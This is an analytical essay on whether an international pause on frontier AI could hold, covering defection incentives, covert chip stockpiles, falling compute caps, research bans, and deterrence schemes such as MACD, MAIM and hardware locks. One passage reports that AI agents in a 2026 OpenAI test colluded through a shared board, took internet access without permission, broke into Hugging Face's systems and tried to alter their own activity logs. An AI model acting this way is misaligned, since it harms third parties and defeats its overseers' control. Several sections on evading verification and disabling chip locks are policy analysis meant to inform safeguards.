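Each country's suspicion can then increase the other's. Suppose country A thinks there is a 10% chance that B's leaders are greedy. That alone would not make A defect. But A also knows that B has doubts about A, and thinks there is a 5% chance that B would defect first out of fear even if its leaders are not greedy. A then puts the total chance that B defects at 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, which is over the limit. Schelling described the same spiral in 1960 for surprise nuclear attacks.

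Anthropic's position on pausing resembles the one in the table. Tom's Hardware reports that the company says it would pause only if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that did not want a pause might also say this, and an outsider cannot easily tell the difference. Governments would have the same problem judging each other's intentions.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains two opposing views of what makes fear worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which countries do not know how advanced their rivals are, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, partly because a country that believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. A pause removes the speed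 but can prolong the uncertainty, because even if inspectors confirm what each country's best permitted model can do, they may not be able to tell how quickly that country could build a better one.

### If the winner loses as well

Everything so far assumes that a defector could use what it built. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject this assumption in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, including the people who built it.

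Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until it behaves well in training, rather than specifying its goals directly, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. A superintelligence would then act on whatever goals it had acquired, which would be very unlikely to include human survival. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence to learn from it. On this view, unused training capacity increases the danger, because more people can build the fatal system and can build it sooner, but it does not increase what a defector would gain.

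During a breakout, the defector would also have to attempt the hardest version of the problem quickly and in secret, perhaps using techniques that others had banned because nobody could supervise them. Even companies under less pressure have lost control of AI agents. In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents set up a shared message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

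A government's temptation to break out of the halt depends on how likely it thinks ruin is. Suppose it values a superintelligence under its control at 20, ruin at −20, and staying in the halt at 2. Even if nobody could catch it, a government that puts the chance of ruin at 45% gains nothing by breaking out, because the expected value is 0.55 × 20 − 0.45 × 20 = 2, the same as staying. If an overhang doubles the value of the superintelligence to 40, a government would accept a risk of ruin of up to 63%. A government that puts the chance at 95% would need that value to reach 420 before breaking out matched staying. So the size of the overhang is almost irrelevant to the temptation if a government is as certain of ruin as Yudkowsky and Soares, but it does matter if the government is more moderately pessimistic.

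Under their view, fear of a rival is also no reason to join a race. In the table above, a government does better by breaking the halt than by being left behind. A government that expects ruin either way gains nothing by breaking the halt, but it would have a strong reason to stop its rival by sabotage or force.

A government that believed superintelligence would bring mutual ruin could still defect to build a model slightly better than its rival's, for espionage or weapons design, and intend to stop there. Nobody knows where it would be safe to stop, and with AI systems doing the research, the government might have only days to decide. It would still be tempted to go one step further, and its belief in mutual ruin would do little to prevent that.

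### Whether a lead becomes power

Other sceptics accept that a defector might control its new AI but doubt that this would give it much power over other countries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out one version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting them, and argue that people and organisations limit how fast adoption happens. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

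A defector would face similar delays. It might have a brilliant weapons designer within weeks, but it would still have to build factories, test the weapons and retrain its forces while its rivals responded. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems might improve quickly at making AI more efficient without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case, even an explosion in AI research could produce a smaller advantage than its speed suggests.

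James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. To overcome such a deterrent, Fearon argues, an AI-enabled attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

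Either operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could move its missiles at random, add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or deliver bombs by other routes. Fearon concludes that being first to advanced AI would not give a country a large enough military advantage to justify panic or preventive attack.

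This is a good reason to doubt that a lead would allow one nuclear power to conquer another, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would help with smaller aims. Fearon accepts that a temporary advantage in cyberattack or targeting could help a country seize territory such as Taiwan, and that a defender's ability to respond depends partly on how much time it has. A breakout that takes weeks would leave the defender little time. The defector might also keep its lead in AI without defeating its rival's nuclear forces, if it could disable the rival's data centres for a year and the rival did not consider that worth a nuclear confrontation.

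Chan and colleagues think a country might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace, but they say it might also fail because experiments take time, factories need materials, and rivals may copy the new methods. The robots in Plan A's scenario would reduce some of these obstacles by shortening the delay between having a better design and using it.

A country that comes second may also lose less than the payoff table shows. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that China might be content to let the United States get there first, then copy the results and use them more effectively. A government with that strategy has little reason to go first out of fear.

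### What governments believe

Mueller argues that deterrence depends more on what leaders believe about advanced AI than on what it can do. Even if Fearon is right, a government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive lead may still break the halt or attack. Nor will the danger deter a government that thinks its own engineers can control a superintelligence, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about it.

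Some influential people already believe that a lead could last. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Statements like this can attract investment and political support before a halt. During a halt, they would give each government a reason to suspect that the other believes this too.

A halt may do little to settle these disagreements, since the best evidence would come from building the systems it forbids. Opinions would still change as new leaders took office and research progressed, and a government that once expected ruin might decide that the risk had become acceptable.

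When several governments can break a halt, the most optimistic one decides whether it lasts. If each has an independent 10% chance of concluding that a breakout is safe and worthwhile, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two governments and 65% with ten.

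## Hidden projects and limits that tighten as training gets cheaper

A government that expects a strong response to an open breakout may prefer to train in secret. It would have to use chips it had never declared, and once inspectors were watching the factories it might not get any more. Even without more chips, better training methods would bring it closer every year to being able to train a forbidden model.

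Suppose a covert project has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train with the methods known when the halt begins. The training run would take 1,157 days. If training efficiency triples every year, a run that starts one year into the halt would take 386 days, and one that starts after three years would take 43. Even if the project lost a fifth of its chips to wear each year, its effective training capacity would still grow 2.4-fold a year.

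Such a project can gain by waiting. If a run would take R years when started today, a project that waits w years and then trains with the better methods finishes after

w + R/3^w years.

A project whose run would take longer than 332 days today finishes soonest if it waits until the run would take 332 days (1/ln 3 years). In the example, the project waits 415 days and the model is ready on day 747 instead of day 1,157. Inspectors might therefore find no illegal training in the first year because nobody yet had a reason to start.

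The project also needs access to the better methods. A small secret team with few chips for experiments would discover some itself but would gain much more from other groups' published research.

### How many chips a government could hide

A supplement from the AI Futures Project, quoted by a reader beneath the project's research agenda, estimates how large a covert project could be under Plan A. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its own part of the plan. China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the project.

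In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 1.5% missing, slightly above the top of the estimated range. One of the plan's authors gives a median of roughly 0.5%.

Chip smuggling provides a rough comparison. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median is roughly 3% of the world's stock, about twice the top of Plan A's range. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 of these chips, so perhaps 1.6% of world compute went to China without leaving a public trace. Inspectors under Plan A would have far better access than journalists, since China would have agreed to let them in. But they might face a government that was hiding chips with more resources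 than any smuggler has.

In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The table shows how long covert projects of different sizes would take to match a year of progress by those 100 million chips. It uses the AI Futures Project's range of estimates for how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress, with the best guess in the middle column.

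| Hidden share of world compute | H100-equivalents | 3.5 times slower per tenfold cut | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 29 years | 126 years | 274 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 10 years | 26 years | 44 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 7 years | 16 years | 25 years |

Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which fits the bottom row of the table. The plan's own scenario is harder to reconcile with the table. In one branch, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100-equivalents and reaches superintelligence around 2044, about 14 years after the pause takes full effect. If each tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, the shortage of chips alone would delay that date by several decades. Much of the difference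 probably comes from the algorithms that other companies publish.

One of the plan's authors estimates that a covert project could obtain and use 38% of the world's progress if companies publish nearly all their training code and algorithms. The share falls to 24% if selected auditors see the research and release only redacted reports, and to 7% if those auditors work in long-term isolation and tell the outside world almost nothing. But the same author thinks secrecy would also leave outsiders with less of the information relevant to safety decisions. They would get 90% of it under full publication, 40% under the redacted reports and none under isolation.

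This author estimates about a 20% chance over ten years that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act. The estimate already allows for the possibility that neither country tries. The median project would need more than a decade, so the main danger is a faster one. A larger diversion, a stolen model or a new method that needs few chips could each shorten the time considerably. The AI Futures Project says that many on its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

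Suspicion of a covert project could also end a halt, even if the project never succeeds. Scher and colleagues note that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. As training gets cheaper, even a small, unused stockpile of undeclared chips becomes more frightening.

Plan A lets capability rise mainly through declared chips, so a covert project falls further behind the legal ones. However, its ability to train a dangerous model depends on how many chips it has, not on its share of the world total. To rule out 1.5 million hidden chips in a world stock of 200 million, inspectors have to account for 99.25% of the stock. If the stock grows a hundredfold, they have to account for 99.9925% to rule out the same 1.5 million.

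### Who could lower the limit

A tightening limit is meant to keep a halt effective as training methods improve. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The ceiling would be lowered over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. He did not specify how high it should be, when it should be lowered or who should decide.

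A draft treaty that Andrea Miotti co-wrote later that year filled in some of this. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10²¹. Members would meet a year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the upper limit. They would formally recognise that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, but the draft doesn't require them to lower the limit or include a voting rule for doing so. An international agency would eventually adjust both limits, but members promise only to negotiate about that agency in good faith.

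MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could keep using models that existed before the agreement, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days.

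Under that draft, the Director-General, who heads a technical body, could immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body would propose less urgent changes, and either country could block them.

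| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight above | Who could lower the limits | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | no figure | no figure | not specified | over the following years |
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | member states, later an agency | reviews at least once a year |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Director-General for 30 days, then the US and China together | at any time |

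None of these proposals includes a formula for lowering the limit automatically. If efficiency triples every year, the cap has to fall by about 9% every 30 days to keep pace. Under MIRI's draft, a country could let a cut it disliked expire by refusing to approve it. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that the cap fell on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to stop it. Either country could then keep the cuts going by refusing to stop them, but the schedule could be far too strict or too loose, because nobody can predict how fast methods will improve.

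### What a constant level of capability requires

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps the capability of permitted models constant is, after t years,

10²⁴ / gᵗ.

MIRI uses a growth rate of 3x a year and calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a run time it calls unprecedentedly long. The table shows how both figures change, and how small an undeclared cluster would have to be for the run to still take 730 days.

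| Years into the halt | Cap for constant capability | Equivalent run on 16 H100s | Cluster that would still need 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 730 days | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 243 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4.2 | 10²² | 7 days | 0.16 |

By the third year, a single H100 would be too powerful to leave undeclared. Even at the start, the protection is shorter than 730 days, because under the waiting rule above, a group with 16 H100s would start after 262 days and finish on day 594.

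After 4.2 years, the ban threshold would have fallen to 10²² FLOP, the level above which runs originally needed only approval. If negotiators kept the approval threshold a hundred times lower than the ban threshold, it would then be 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 reaches in about 28 hours. MIRI chose 10²² as the original approval threshold partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not exceed it by accident.

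If the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, permitted models become more capable as training methods improve. At 3x a year, a legal run after about 15 months could match one that would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, roughly the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. After 4.2 years, it could match one that would have needed 10²⁶. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one or two years after publication. Methods would improve three- to ninefold by then, so the first models trained under the cap could be about as capable as DeepSeek-R1, or better.

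MIRI wants to start with such a low cap because each threefold reduction gives negotiators about another year before they have to lower it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore gives them about four years more than a cap of 10²⁶. But a low cap on declared training doesn't restrict undeclared clusters. A group that is already breaking the law will stop at 10²⁴ FLOP only if it lacks the chips or time to go further, so the limit on cluster size has to fall as well.

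A sudden algorithmic advance would be harder to handle than steady improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by 7.2x, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery during a halt would immediately shorten the 730-day run to 101 days. They point out that steady improvement would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, while a discovery like this might give very little.

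The technical body might also struggle to measure progress. It could learn something from permitted training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but MIRI's whitelist would restrict those runs to old methods, so the body would learn how well newer methods worked only if inspectors caught someone using a forbidden one. Even a very low cap on training would not stop people from getting better results out of existing models by running them differently or letting them work longer on each problem.

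### The cost of a lower limit

Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. They set the limit at 16 H100s partly because lower limits get harder to enforce, although they leave open a cut to eight. MIRI admits that even a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". One year of threefold progress would require lowering the limit from 16 chips to five.

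Lower limits also make inspections less effective. MIRI's draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. That might be enough if the suspected sites were a few large buildings with their own power supply. If a country had 2,000 small sites capable of a prohibited run, inspectors could check 1% of them a year. The United States and China would each have to approve every inspection, including those on their own territory, so a government running a covert project could refuse. Refusing would look suspicious, but the other government would have to decide what to do without proof.

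In Gan's model, doubling the cost of monitoring prevents any agreement from starting. If the training limit falls during an agreement, monitoring costs more because inspectors have to cover more and smaller sites. Growing chip production and rule changes also add to their work. Under MIRI's draft, a developer that wants to train above the lower threshold has to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. If that threshold fell a hundredfold, far more university laboratories and small companies would have to do the same.

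Each reduction in the limit also gives members a reason to reconsider the agreement. A hospital group might need a special exemption to retrain a model it trained legally two years earlier. MIRI's draft would allow exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other uses that the Director-General considers safe. These would make the agreement easier to accept, but each one would need supervision, because a developer could use a permitted project to work on general methods.

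Lowering the cap would also burden countries unequally, because developers could keep using models they had trained before the halt, including ones far above the cap. A country with many good old models would lose less than one that still hoped to train its own. The second country might use its veto, or demand something in return for not using it. Under Miotti's draft, it could also leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

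In the inequality from the first section, lowering the cap reduces S, the value of staying in, for anyone who wanted to train a model just under the old cap, but it doesn't reduce W, the gain from a successful breakout. A government with a million declared chips would still have all of them, along with any new methods, so it could break out just as quickly.

Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could separately limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to prevent a build-up that would let a country leave the agreement and develop superintelligence quickly. This would slow the growth of the overhang itself, but it would be optional, and both countries would have to agree to it.

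Both a fixed cap and a falling cap therefore have drawbacks as long as methods keep improving. A fixed cap will eventually let developers train forbidden capabilities legally, while a falling cap makes the agreement more expensive and less popular and leaves the overhang in place. A falling cap is probably better in the first few years, when inspectors can still enforce the limits and the reductions affect few people. Later, the limits apply to equipment that ordinary people own.

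### When the hardware is ordinary

MIRI and its critics largely agree on where this leads. Scher and colleagues write that if efficiency keeps tripling every year, widespread consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Barnett used similar reasoning in 2023 to argue against an indefinite pause. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $1 million then, and by one estimate based on the human brain, that might eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, Barnett argued, ordinary progress could bring the price back to its old level in about a decade. Algorithms were improving faster, halving the compute needed for a given result in computer vision roughly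 every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a $1 million run to about $2,500 in five years.

Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said this was uncertain. One reply to his essay was that people and governments would almost certainly end the pause before accepting that. This may be right, but then the concern is instability rather than tyranny, since the pause would last only as long as people tolerated its enforcement.

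Alexander answers a more recent version of the complaint in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips, which are very different from those in a phone or laptop. An H100 costs about $40,000, and a few companies make and buy nearly all such chips. Alexander compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which burden factories and pharmacies with paperwork but haven't made the country a surveillance state.

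Combining consumer devices to train a model is very inefficient, because data moves slowly between them and each has little memory. According to Alexander, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could secretly enlist.

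If production of consumer devices approached twice its current level, the plan would have governments limit production through tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to approach that level in the mid-2030s if it keeps growing at current rates. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but some people might pay more for one.

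This is a good answer for current hardware and methods. But if efficiency triples every year, the share of the world's devices needed to match today's frontier model falls from 5–10% to about 0.2–0.4% in three years, and to 0.02–0.04% in five. MIRI's cap is far below the compute of a frontier run, so breaking it would take an even smaller share. Coordinating even 0.02% of the world's devices would be very difficult, and a government could probably train in secret more easily with a few hundred undeclared H100s. Still, the safety margin that Alexander describes depends on Plan A's restraint on software, and would disappear within years if that restraint failed.

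### Restricting the research

MIRI mainly proposes slowing efficiency growth so that the limits do not have to fall as fast. The table shows how much time this could gain.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Years until the cap has to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Equivalent of the 730-day run after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 25 | 422 days |
| 1.5x | 11 | 216 days |
| 2x | 6.6 | 91 days |
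| 3x | 4.2 | 27 days |
| 10x | 2.0 | 18 hours |

If a ban on research cut efficiency growth from 3x to 1.5x a year, negotiators would have 11 years instead of four before the cap fell to 10²². The ban would also slow the growth of W because a defector would have fewer new methods to use. A lower cap cannot slow that growth. The rate of efficiency growth therefore matters more to the stability of a long halt than the cap's starting level.

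MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on training outside monitored facilities, better AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but a technical division would prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues describe such restrictions as controversial and normally a bad idea. The draft would still allow research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if it did not advance general abilities.

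To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Whether officials could do all this depends on how many people they would have to watch.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. A government could plausibly keep in touch with a group that small. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and between several million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The ban is much easier to enforce if only those few hundred people can make important discoveries.

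Such controls have some precedent. In the United States, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped nuclear scientists find peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. But anyone who wanted to use this knowledge to build a weapon still had to obtain uranium or plutonium, whereas an AI researcher may need only a computer to test a new idea.

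Barnett thought this problem was nearly insurmountable. In his view, most algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, and stopping it would require the police to suppress what people normally regard as free speech. MIRI is more optimistic because it expects most researchers to obey the law and want a steady job, and it expects intelligence agencies to notice large projects. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on a new kind of AI, and that such a system might need far less compute than current ones.

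A research ban can slow the overhang's growth but cannot easily reverse past growth, because inspectors cannot confiscate an algorithm as they can a chip.

A narrower approach would discourage only the methods that help small training runs. The AI Futures Project suggests looking for ways to reward algorithms that work well only at large scale, because these would help legal projects but not covert ones. The transformer only partly fits that description, since it also helped small runs, and researchers under a cap would have trouble identifying better candidates.

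AI systems may make research restrictions harder to enforce. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence research just by running. Kwa estimates that by 2026, coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers nearly three times as productive. MIRI had warned that governments would find the restrictions harder to verify if many people had access to AI that could do AI research. Inspectors would then have to check what permitted models were working on as well as what developers were training, and they would miss much of the research if they only interviewed a few thousand human experts.

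## Threats to destroy or disable a defector's compute

Inspectors may miss some hidden chips, but most of the overhang would be in declared data centres, which the other parties could threaten to destroy if the owner broke the halt. In the first section's example, when the gain from a breakout doubled, the other parties needed a 72% chance of stopping it, up from 53%, to deter it. A heavier penalty could bring the required chance back to 53%, but the defector's loss would have to rise from 5 to 13.75.

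The defector also has to believe the threat. Its rivals must be able to notice the breakout and destroy the chips in time, and they must be willing to do so. If each of these three conditions has an 80% chance of holding, the threat works only 51% of the time, which is too low to deter defection even with the heavier penalty.

### How Plan A's threat would work

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). If the deal collapses, each side destroys the computing capacity the other has built since signing, so that both return to roughly where they started. The arrangement has four parts, according to Kokotajlo in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) and Davidson in Forethought's critique.

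1. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival can reach them. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds in Canada. Chip factories and robots go into special zones that the rival can also destroy.
2. The new chips run only while they keep receiving coded messages from the rival government.
3. Each country keeps a reserve of compute in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, that matches its level before the deal.
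4. If one country finds that the other has broken the deal, it stops sending the codes and seizes or destroys the other's data centres. It has to expect the same in return.

Kokotajlo thinks either the codes or the foreign sites might be enough, but recommends both. Withholding a code hurts nobody, though each side may worry that the other has found a way to bypass the lock. Foreign sites are cruder but harder to cheat. If Chinese troops marched on an American data centre in Mongolia, its staff would probably wreck the chips to prevent their capture. Missiles aimed at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could by contrast easily start a world war.

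Finding countries to host the data centres may be difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes a reader who could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada had been chosen as a soft target. Mowshowitz did not think this part of the plan would be especially hard if the economics worked. Kokotajlo would look for another host, and expects some countries to welcome the influence that comes with hosting. But a host could destroy the data centres too, so the two main parties would have to agree on who else could have that power.

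Even if it worked perfectly, MACD would remove only the hardware part of the overhang. Suppose compute has grown a hundredfold since the deal, and known but prohibited methods are ten times more efficient than the permitted ones. Destroying the new chips would cut the overhang from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of ten, because both sides would still know the prohibited methods.

### Sabotage without an agreement

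In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a similar kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. If one country makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might quietly corrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that sabotage is relatively easy and that AI powers already face this threat.

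Mowshowitz calls MACD a version of MAIM, but they differ in what the attacker has to destroy and what it could lose. Under MAIM, each country keeps its data centres on its own territory, which makes a physical attack more dangerous. The attacker can target a single project and need not assume it will lose all its own new chips.

An overhang makes this kind of targeted sabotage less effective. Suppose a country owns K times as many chips as it needs to complete a breakout before its rivals can respond in some other way. To stop it, they have to disable at least

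1 − 1/K

of its chips. If K is 1.25, disabling 20% is enough. If K is 10, they have to disable 90%, and if K is 100, 99%. Better methods raise K as well, because they reduce the number of chips that a breakout needs. If efficiency triples every year, K rises from 1.25 to 10 in less than two years without anyone buying a chip.

Critics at RAND and the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They argued, broadly, that a nuclear power retaliates after an attack everyone can see, while a saboteur has to strike first, without knowing exactly how far its rival has got or whether the damage will last. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that deterrence can work without perfect intelligence. This is true in principle, since rivals need only a good enough chance of stopping a breakout. But an overhang raises the chance of success they need and makes each act of sabotage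 less likely to succeed.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argued in 2025 against racing to build advanced AI, think deterrence could play a role but note that technology may make it temporary. Sabotage works best while dangerous training requires a few enormous buildings. Once a few hundred chips are enough, a saboteur may not be able to find the target.

### Locks built into the chips

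Plan A's coded messages are one way to control chips through their hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines others, in which each AI chip would carry an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been computing, and could block forbidden work.

Countries could use this hardware in two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide evidence, and governments respond to violations by other means, probably including restarting their own programmes. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden training, and changing the rules requires signatures from all or most participants.

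Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably leave less to gain from defecting first than the ruleset would, although the ruleset looks safer because no government can abandon it overnight. Under verification, a country that catches its rival cheating can immediately restart training on its own unrestricted chips. Under the ruleset, a country that secretly learned to defeat the locks could race while its rivals were still bound, and they might need a long time to unlock their own chips.

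Their model puts this in numbers. Let cooperation be worth 1 to each country, winning a race U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe in a race and P is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as

U × (1 − p) × P < 1.

With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, the agreement holds unless a country that defects first has at least a 74% chance of winning (P). Fast verification should keep P much closer to 50%. But if an overhang raises U to 2, the limit falls to 56%, and the agreement can tolerate only a very small head start.

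Aarne and Petrie consider a ruleset more stable if a breach could be decisive within hours. They did not find such fast breaches plausible in 2025, but Davidson fears that a large enough stock of chips could allow something close to them. Aarne and Petrie also warn that verification leaves much unrestricted compute in place, so a collapse could lead to an extremely fast race. The prospect of such a race might discourage defection.

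Plan A's codes create a further risk because each government controls the codes that keep the other's chips running. If the United States secretly disabled the locks on its own chips and then stopped sending codes to China, China's chips would stop while American chips kept running. China could still attack the data centres in Mongolia, which is a good reason to have both mechanisms, but only after losing most of its own compute. In Powell's terms, the lock would have increased the advantage of moving first.

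Better engineering could reduce this risk. Each bloc could supply its own security processor for every chip, and the chip would shut down if the two processors gave conflicting outputs. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. They would then have a 63% chance of catching at least one sabotaged chip if there were 1,000, and would be nearly certain to catch one if there were 10,000. Large-scale tampering in the factory would therefore be hard to hide. A flaw in the software that all the chips share would be much more dangerous, because whoever found it might unlock them all at once.

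The same study suggests letting a chip run if any one of several major governments licenses it. This would prevent one hostile government from switching off another country's economy. But a defector that belonged to the group could license its own chips, so the lock would be useless against it.

### Noticing and striking in time

Davidson doubts that the parties could detect a violation quickly enough. Even if a breakout takes weeks, which seems more likely than a day, the defector could keep copying its newest models and methods to a safe place. In Davidson's scenario, the defector would compromise the verification equipment, start the intelligence explosion in secret, and prepare to defend its own data centres and attack its rival's as soon as anyone noticed. If the rival struck in the third week, the defector would lose its new chips but keep three weeks of progress and its reserve.

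Kokotajlo proposes letting everyone monitor research data centres. If auditors visit once a month, a company can do as it likes until the next visit. There may also be too few auditors, or they may lack the expertise, to recognise dangerous training that developers present as safety research. Under Plan A, research data centres would publish logs of their activity in real time, and rival companies and governments would have strong reasons to study them.

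This should work well against a reckless company, but less well against a government that falsifies the logs. A defector with AI systems as good as human experts could use millions of them to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that developers everywhere should train their models to refuse such work. He concedes that this is tricky, because the people who strengthen the monitoring have to study the same weaknesses.

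A rival that detects a violation still has to reach the chips, and by then the defector may have disabled the locks, disrupted the rival's forces and flown in troops to protect the sites. Davidson proposes keeping a country's armed forces away from its own data centres and out of the countries around them.

A third AI power makes the arrangement harder to maintain. If Europe caught up, it might place some data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone. If it could reach half of Europe's chips, for instance, the formula above implies that it would fail whenever Europe had more than twice as many chips as the breakout required. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, and China might be Europe's partner in the breakout.

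### Choosing to lose one's own data centres

Davidson is most worried that a government able to destroy a defector's compute would decide not to. In nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia's cities because Russia would destroy American cities. By the same reasoning, China should not destroy America's data centres, because America would destroy China's. Fear of retaliation therefore protects the country that broke the deal. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which succeeds when nobody attacks, MACD depends on a country being ready to attack first and accept the retaliation.

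Carrying out this threat would become more damaging as the overhang grows, because the chips that a defector could turn to research are the same kind that run each country's economy. Destroying the data centres would not be enough. If the factories survived, the defector could replace its chips, and if its robots survived, they could rebuild the factories. By the later years of Plan A, carrying out the threat in full would destroy most of the physical economy on both sides. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American limits on its chip exports, and far more companies would oppose destruction on this scale.

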